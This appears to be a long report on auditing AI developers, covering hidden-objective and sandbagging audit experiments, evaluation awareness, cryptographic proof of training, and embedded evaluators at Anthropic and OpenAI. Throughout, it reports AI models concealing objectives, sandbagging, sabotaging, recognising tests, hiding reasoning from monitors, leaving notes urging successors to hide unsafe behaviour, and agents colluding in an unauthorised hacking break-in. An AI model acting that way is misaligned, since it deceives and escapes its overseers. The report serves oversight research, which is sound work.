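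An auditor with inside access could refute the claim about graders by finding one genuine log entry that shows a grader received the model's reasoning. The auditor could confirm the claim only within a limit, such as "with 95% confidence, this happened in fewer than 1% of tasks", and only if the records were complete and genuine.

### Experiments with planted faults

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, is the best-known test of auditors. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors made by reward models, which are AI graders. One of these invented errors was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that were described in the documents but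 that it had not been trained to exploit, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of pleasing graders.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that could inspect its weights and search its training data all found the hidden objective. They used conversations with the model, searches of the data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective. This is consistent with the case for inside access, although one team's failure is weak evidence.

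Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* set AI agents the same puzzle. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and the researchers pooled their findings automatically, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again key to solving it. A second kind of agent wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Anthropic had developed the first agent on the same puzzle used to test it, so its success rate might be lower on a new one.

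A broader test found lower success rates on harder cases. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to admit to it. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time, even with ten guesses allowed. The best tool, which fed the model many fragments of raw text and collected its continuations, raised this to 58.0%. The average across tools was only 22.2% for the hardest group of models, which the researchers had trained on example conversations with an explicit penalty for confessions.

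In AuditBench, tools for inspecting a model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. None of the AuditBench tools searched the training data, so this result is weak evidence about the value of access to that data, even though it seems to contradict the earlier results. The agent using the tools also caused some of the failures. In one case the tools pointed to competitive programming, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing answers to software tests directly into its code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

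Auditors can do very badly when someone is trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform in tests. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which did poorly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

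The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging. The auditors classified two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. The experiment resembles an audit of a malicious developer, since people had trained the models specifically to escape detection, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to find.

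Auditors did much better against models that weren't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that weren't saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts, but its overall summary left them out and they barely affected its average scores.

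In all these experiments, researchers hid the faults in models. Honest mistakes should be easier to find in training records, which, unlike models, can't be trained to conceal what they contain. But a company that wants to deceive an auditor has more ways to do it than a model does, such as deleting files, withholding them or telling its staff what to say.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, also weakens behavioural tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its chain of thought. Mythos Preview is one of the models whose reasoning Anthropic accidentally exposed to its reward function, but this doesn't establish that the error caused the omission.

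If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, auditors will see too little misbehaviour. Auditors could easily correct for this if the suspicion arose at random. For example, a model that suspected 30% of tests and never misbehaved in them would show a habit with a true rate of 10% in about 7% of tests. But a model is probably most suspicious of scenarios that look like traps, which auditors depend on to reveal the most dangerous behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that could recognise an audit, and name this as a gap in their work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an attempt to make audits harder to recognise. Researchers measured how easily test transcripts could be told from real use, and gave the auditing agent resources from real deployments.

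Records of past training stay the same whether or not the model recognises the audit. But engineers may take more care with a run they know an outsider will inspect, so an auditor should include some runs that ended before anyone agreed to the audit.

### Cryptographic proof of training

So far, the auditor has had to rely on records that the company keeps and could change. Cryptography can make later changes detectable. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme based on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The company computes hashes of its training data and settings, combines them step by step into a single "root" hash, and signs it. It can later reveal one item, and the auditor can check that item against the signed root without seeing the others. For a complete check, the auditor repeats the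 training and checks whether the weights match.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. They add two safeguards. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, so that it can't pick a convenient one later. The second safeguard uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the training log lists immediately before it, the verifier has reason to suspect the log. In their experiments, these procedures caught all the known attacks on an earlier approach called proof of learning.

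Repeating a whole frontier run would be absurdly expensive. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) builds on proof of learning, in which the verifier repeats only selected segments. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint *W*ᵢ, trains on the next *k* batches in the log, and compares the result *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ with the checkpoint that the developer saved at that point:

‖*W*′ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*ᵢ₊ₖ‖ ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because training on identical inputs can give slightly different weights. If ε is too small, the verifier will reject honest records, and if it is too large, forged ones may pass. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) identifies the choice of segments as a key difficulty, since checking more segments takes more computation but catches more forgeries. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100 at random. If the developer forged 5% of the segments, the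 verifier has a 99.4% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer forged only one, the chance is 1%.

Even this takes a lot of computation and storage. Repeating 1% of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Each saved copy of the weights would take up more than 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the verifier also needs other data to resume training.

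Secrecy is another obstacle, because the verifier has to use the developer's weights and data, which the developer would probably not want to reveal. Encryption protects them in storage, but the verifier must decrypt them to repeat the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests a trusted third party with a legal duty of confidentiality, which still leaves the problem of choosing an auditor.

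Reinforcement learning is even harder to replay than pre-training. The model generates much of its own training material, an AI grader may give different scores to the same answer, and a task may depend on a website or program that has since changed. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records in AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two levels they consider not yet feasible.

The claim about graders concerns the text that reached the grader, so proof of training data, which covers the data that produced the weights, would not settle it by itself. A developer could adapt the idea with little extra work by signing a hash of the exact text it sends to each grader at the time of scoring. An auditor could later choose attempts at random and ask to see the matching text. The developer could then no longer edit its logs unnoticed after discovering an error. It could still record false text from the start,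 leaving out reasoning that the grader had read. The auditor could expose this by scoring the recorded text again, but only where the reasoning had affected the original score.

Planting faults in training records instead of models could settle the dispute over whether auditors are ready. A developer would copy the records of a finished run several times and alter some of the copies so that graders appeared to have read the reasoning in 8%, 0.5% or 0.01% of tasks. Independent teams would examine the copies with AAL-2 access, and in half of the trials the staff who answered their questions would try to hide the fault. If the teams found most of the 0.5% faults and rarely reported faults in unaltered records, developers could no longer argue that the methods are too immature for a legal duty. If the teams succeeded only when the staff cooperated, audits would still be useful for catching carelessness,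 but supporters of state control would have a good argument for inspectors who can seize records.

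## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see, and what they found

Outside evaluators see far more than they did in 2024, and they have used what they saw to correct a developer in public. The depth of their access still varies widely between companies, and even between evaluators working with the same company. Defenders of developer discretion can point out that developers have let in a growing number of outsiders without a law requiring it. Supporters of mandatory audits answer that developers still decide what evaluators see and can withdraw access later.

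### Short tests before release

In 2024, an outside evaluation was usually a set of tests on a nearly finished model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes two. METR had the model work as an agent on 77 multi-step tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend. It gave GPT-4o 14 tasks that tested how well the model could reason about itself and others, and judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Neither organisation could have used these results to check how OpenAI had trained the model.

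METR objected when people called such work auditing, and said it had no official oversight role. One of its staff argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information held evaluators back more than any lack of capacity or expertise at METR. This complicates the Frontier Model Forum's later argument that few organisations can assess a frontier model rigorously, because evaluators can't learn to use deep access if they never get it.

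OpenAI gradually offered outside evaluators more access. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside assessors of its reasoning model o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test the model's capacity for long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. The teams used their own methods instead of repeating the company's.

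Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that more tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. How dangerous a model is also depends on company procedures that tests of the model don't examine, such as whether monitors cover every deployment.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, shows how much training records can add to outside testing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested the model and some pre-release checkpoints for deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no evidence that the risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than in comparison models. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has disclosed that during training Sol began leaving instructions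 advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The two findings are compatible, because a model that behaves in an alarming way may still be no more likely than its predecessors to cause a catastrophe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a long pilot report arguing that one of its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and asked METR to judge the argument. According to METR, the evidence included general capability tests, tests for particular dangers, the results of an alignment audit, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault. Anthropic also described its safeguards and how its deployed models had behaved.

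This type of review is better suited to finding gaps in an argument than to finding false evidence, since the reviewer starts from what the company has chosen to present. METR expected verification to become more important and thought its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Even so, the public learned from this pilot that Anthropic had not kept Claude Opus 4's chain of thought out of its training.

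METR's *Featured Research* lists two further reviews of Anthropic's reports, both from 2026. The first, in March, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The second, in May, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed with this conclusion but rejected Anthropic's reasons for it, which makes the review the best example so far of an outside evaluator doing both.

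METR read the February risk report, extra material that Anthropic had not published, and some confidential information from an earlier review. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's blank answer as a "no".

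The argument also had a larger gap. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, but a model that automates only part of AI research could still speed it up a great deal and contribute to the same danger. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

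METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what the criticism changed, whereas the second version alone would have made Anthropic's original argument look sounder than it was. The case supports developer discretion, since no law made Anthropic share the material or accept an embarrassing verdict. But because METR used confidential documents to reach that verdict, the case is also evidence against treating publication as a substitute for audit.

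METR also ran a pilot with four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full chains of thought. METR says at the start of the report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed additional information that was important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals almost none of a company's secrets and gives readers some idea of how much the redactions matter.

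### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they at first had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

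METR's 26 August report contained findings that no outsider could have made by studying a released model. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

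Three people could not read all 70,000 messages in six days. At one minute per message, that would take about 146 eight-hour working days, and the team had at most 18 person-days on site. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that the field lacks good ways to oversee what many AI agents working together are doing and why.

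These limits affect the findings about motive more than the counts of messages and participants, which a program can produce fairly reliably once the records are available. The investigators had to infer motive from what the agents did and wrote, and AI assistants sifted much of that text. The inference also depends on how honest the agents' reasoning was. If graders had previously marked these models down for writing about bad intentions, the records of a deliberate attack might contain innocent-looking reasoning.

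The investigation also came after the damage was done. OpenAI decided when the investigators could come and how long they could stay, and it extended the visit but was not required to. A standing arrangement would let outsiders look before an incident and return to the same records without a new invitation.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR staff received laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to give the public evidence and conclusions drawn from material too sensitive to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues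 who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI announced its pilots a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the outside staff embedded assessors. The terms differ for each of the four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe theirs in the most detail. The table also draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

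| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, already at work in October | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December. METR: two planned assessments. Goodfire: analysis during training runs |
| Models and training data | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Apollo: relevant code, datasets, reinforcement learning records and checkpoints. METR: samples from one large run. Transluce: a handful of models with full chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts. Goodfire: models' internal activity |
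| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: pre-approved staff, and others only after involving OpenAI. Transluce: pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Internal messages | Internal tools, on the same footing as above | No access to Slack, the staff messaging system, for any of the four, according to the researcher Sydney Von Arx |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only; no veto on findings about risks, incidents or practices | Apollo: confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
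| Attestation | No such condition in CNA's or UA.News' account | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
| Describing what was withheld | METR may describe redactions and dispute them | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined |

Anthropic offers METR its most generous terms. CNA describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is its only member so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report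 and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

METR's final terms with Anthropic came partly from bargaining over the company's first offer. In the same week as the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. An evaluator with a weaker reputation than METR's might have got less favorable terms.

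The attestation rule may be the most important difference between the two companies. An attestation is a developer's formal confirmation of something an evaluator learned informally. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo in conversation that nobody checked what graders received in one group of tasks. Apollo can't publish the remark unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in people's memories, such as why a manager ignored a warning.

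Transluce accepted a tighter restriction on what it publishes. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will see results only for released models. The Hugging Face break-in happened at the internal stage, which the public results will not cover. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redaction. If Transluce found that tests of the internal model had missed a serious fault, the committee could act, but the public could not tell whether it had.

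OpenAI's alignment evaluations are a good subject for Transluce's outside review because the company relies heavily on them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes them as proxies, since nobody can test a model in every situation. The company recently found that models which reason a lot about what a test is measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although it had expected them to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, which suggests the tests are of some use. So far, OpenAI's own account is the only evidence readers have for either finding.

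Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks even Anthropic's arrangement is too small, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, but Krell answers that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with what an employee reads. The Hugging Face investigation supports him, since its team had more records about a single incident than it could read. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as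 access.

### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo's pilot is the closest of the four to verification. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, so that both sides know beforehand what would count as failure. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors. One report will cover the first claim, and a second will cover the other three.

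**Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo needs to know how graders scored subversive attempts. For a given task, let *r* be the score and compare the averages:

Δ = E[*r* | subversive] − E[*r* | not subversive]

If Δ is above zero, RL pushes the model towards subversion on that task. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts and conceals a failed safety check in 20 of them. If those 20 score 0.8 on average and the rest score 0.6, the grader is rewarding concealment, even though only 2% of attempts involve it. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, the available reasoning and rewards from RL runs, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. This is the right evidence for calculating Δ, but deciding which attempts were subversive is difficult. If Apollo's classifier misses the best-concealed ones, which may also score highest, its estimate of Δ will be too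 low.

Apollo has reason to look closely because it and OpenAI previously found that, as RL progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. Such a model may behave well as long as the graders reward good behaviour, but any flaw in the graders matters more.

A tester can refute the claim that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion by clearly eliciting it once, but failed attempts cannot prove the claim, however many there are. Apollo therefore needs evidence that the tests are strong, for example that they reliably expose models trained to be subversive. It also needs to know whether the model recognised the tests, since Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models behave differently when they are aware of testing and oversight.

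The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use covers every internal session in the agreed period, so Apollo needs a complete list of internal deployments. Random sampling won't help much if attempts are extremely rare, so Apollo must rely on alerts from OpenAI's monitors and then work out what the monitors miss. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Even if that is accurate, some of the 80 may have involved carelessness or bad instructions rather than an attempt to undermine control. Apollo will have to decide what counts as attempted subversion before it examines the cases, or it will be tempted to choose a definition that supports the claim.

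**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** To test this claim, Apollo needs cases in which other evidence, such as the model's actions, shows that subversion took place. It can then check how often a monitor reading the chain of thought would have noticed. If Apollo used only cases the monitor had already caught, the monitor would look perfect. The hardest cases are those in which the model acts subversively without writing about it, because these are also the hardest for Apollo to find.

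The claim that "automated graders did not see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning" bears on the first and the last of these, because training with a grader that reads the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions. With the code and the RL records, Apollo could refute the claim by finding one run in which a grader saw the reasoning. It could confirm the claim only for the models and dates its agreement covers, and only if OpenAI supplied complete records. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

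### What METR asked for and what it received

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It got at least part of what it wanted shortly afterwards. Mother Jones reports that METR's proposal for assessing alignment aims to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. For independent experiments, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools.

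Anthropic's terms, announced the next day, come close to this. OpenAI's do not, and in a footnote it calls the scope of its assessment "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The first phase covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, attempts from training and testing, and records from the system that monitors for misalignment. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI has also given preliminary agreement to a second assessment, of its monitoring, which would follow an earlier exercise in which METR stress-tested OpenAI's monitors.

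Starting with the largest run makes sense, since more training gives a model more opportunity to learn bad behavior. But OpenAI may also have monitored that run most carefully. If a smaller, less closely monitored run produced training data for a later model, a fault could spread to that model, and METR would have no right to examine the smaller run. Still, METR can choose what to examine within the largest run, which makes it harder for OpenAI to influence what METR sees.

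### Altman's pledge

The dispute over OpenAI's terms goes back to 12 September 2026. Anthropic had just committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, calling it "employee-like access". OpenAI presented the November pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several developers signed later in September. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and suspects that the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily and he thinks the four organisations are credible.

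Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio republished the report). She asked readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their own blind spots. An evaluator who has only the records they requested may never learn that they should have requested others.

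Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and one of three safety employees the company later dismissed. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's power to choose which staff the assessors could speak to and, in many cases, to approve the assessors' team members. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be unsympathetic, but the assessors' own announcements include the terms it objects to.

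OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

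The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with the company, says its access "is not comparable" to employee-level access. Anthropic gave METR more access with no more standards to work from, though the lack of standards does explain why OpenAI might start with limited access. OpenAI could still keep the pledge. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although the two sides have not settled the details.

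The narrower access may be enough to test a claim that someone has already written down. Apollo may need only the right code, logs and checkpoints for that, and an employee's laptop might add little. Casual conversation and internal messages are much more useful for finding a problem that nobody has thought to make a claim about. The errors in which graders read chains of thought were problems of this kind until someone noticed them.

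### Results so far

Most of the embedded work has yet to produce a report. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March. On 20 November, METR published a large study of AI systems' research abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), but it used public models, so it is not a test of embedded access. METR's estimate of how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up also appeared in November, within weeks of METR's staff arriving there. thezvi compared that estimate with the company's own figure.

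Transluce has promised to list what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which will help show whether voluntary access is good enough. If OpenAI grants nearly everything, and the refusals don't affect Transluce's conclusions, developer discretion will look much more workable. If it refuses the records that would decide the most important questions, supporters of mandatory audit will have a list of what a law should compel. METR's work offers a second comparison, because it will have examined two developers on very different terms. METR could record where its staff first found each serious problem that the developer didn't already know about. If they found most of these in training records of the kind OpenAI has agreed to share, the missing Slack access matters little. If they found most of them through internal messages and unplanned conversations with the developer's staff, evaluators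 will need the employee-like access that Altman promised.

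## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Supporters of mandatory audit want private auditors to do most of the checking, while supporters of state control doubt that an auditor will report bad news about the company that hired it. So far developers choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts worry this weakens the evaluators' independence. Evidence from pollution control and finance suggests they are right, but also that the same auditors can behave quite differently under better rules.

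### How an auditor loses independence

An auditor who wants a company's next contract has a reason to leave things out of the report. Suppose that reporting a fault lowers the chance of further work by *d*, and that the work is worth *V*. If the auditor keeps quiet, someone may discover the omission, with probability *q*, and this would cost the auditor *L* in fines, lost clients or a lost licence. Keeping quiet pays when

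*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

If the future work is worth $5 million and an honest report lowers the chance of getting it by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. With a 5% chance of discovery, the auditor profits by keeping quiet unless discovery would cost it more than $40 million.

An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the company it evaluates. It needs access to unreleased models for its research, and donors may support it partly because it can get that access. Wanting to be invited back can therefore influence it much as wanting another contract can influence a paid auditor. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

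Owning shares creates a more direct conflict of interest. An auditor who owns stock in a developer loses money if a bad report delays a release, and one who owns stock in a rival may gain. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators will find it hard to avoid depending on the company operationally, since they work on its laptops and in its offices for as long as it lets them stay.

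Personal ties are also common. METR disclosed in one report that it worked out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. But Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. A rule excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody able to do the work.

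### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably made up their readings.

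Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the others under the usual rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
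| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | An independent team repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The fee in the new system was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

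Under the usual system, many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The finding also counts against the argument by Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests.

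The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut back. Those factories had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, and these could include cutting off a factory's electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if nobody checks the auditor, since the factory can pay a bribe on top of it. Checks are weak if the factory still chooses its auditor, because an auditor known to be lenient will keep finding clients. In the inequality above, random assignment and central payment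 brought *d* close to zero, and the repeat measurements raised *q*.

### When issuers pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict in a richer and more sophisticated market. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

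Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored ratings internally was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency had the knowledge to issue more accurate ratings, but the team with that knowledge did not set the ratings investors saw.

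### What carries over to AI

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the state, with more capacity than the new system needed. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These organisations also specialise. SecureBio's ability to test a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, doesn't qualify it to read reinforcement learning logs.

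Repeat checks can be applied more easily to AI training, because the records of a finished training run stay the same, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day and two honest measurements may differ. A second team could re-examine a random fifth of the tasks the auditor examined, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones, and compare the verdicts. For the claim about graders, the two teams should agree almost every time, because a log entry either contains the model's reasoning or does not. They could honestly disagree on questions such as whether a model is safe enough to release, since AI has no equivalent of a legal limit on sulphur dioxide.

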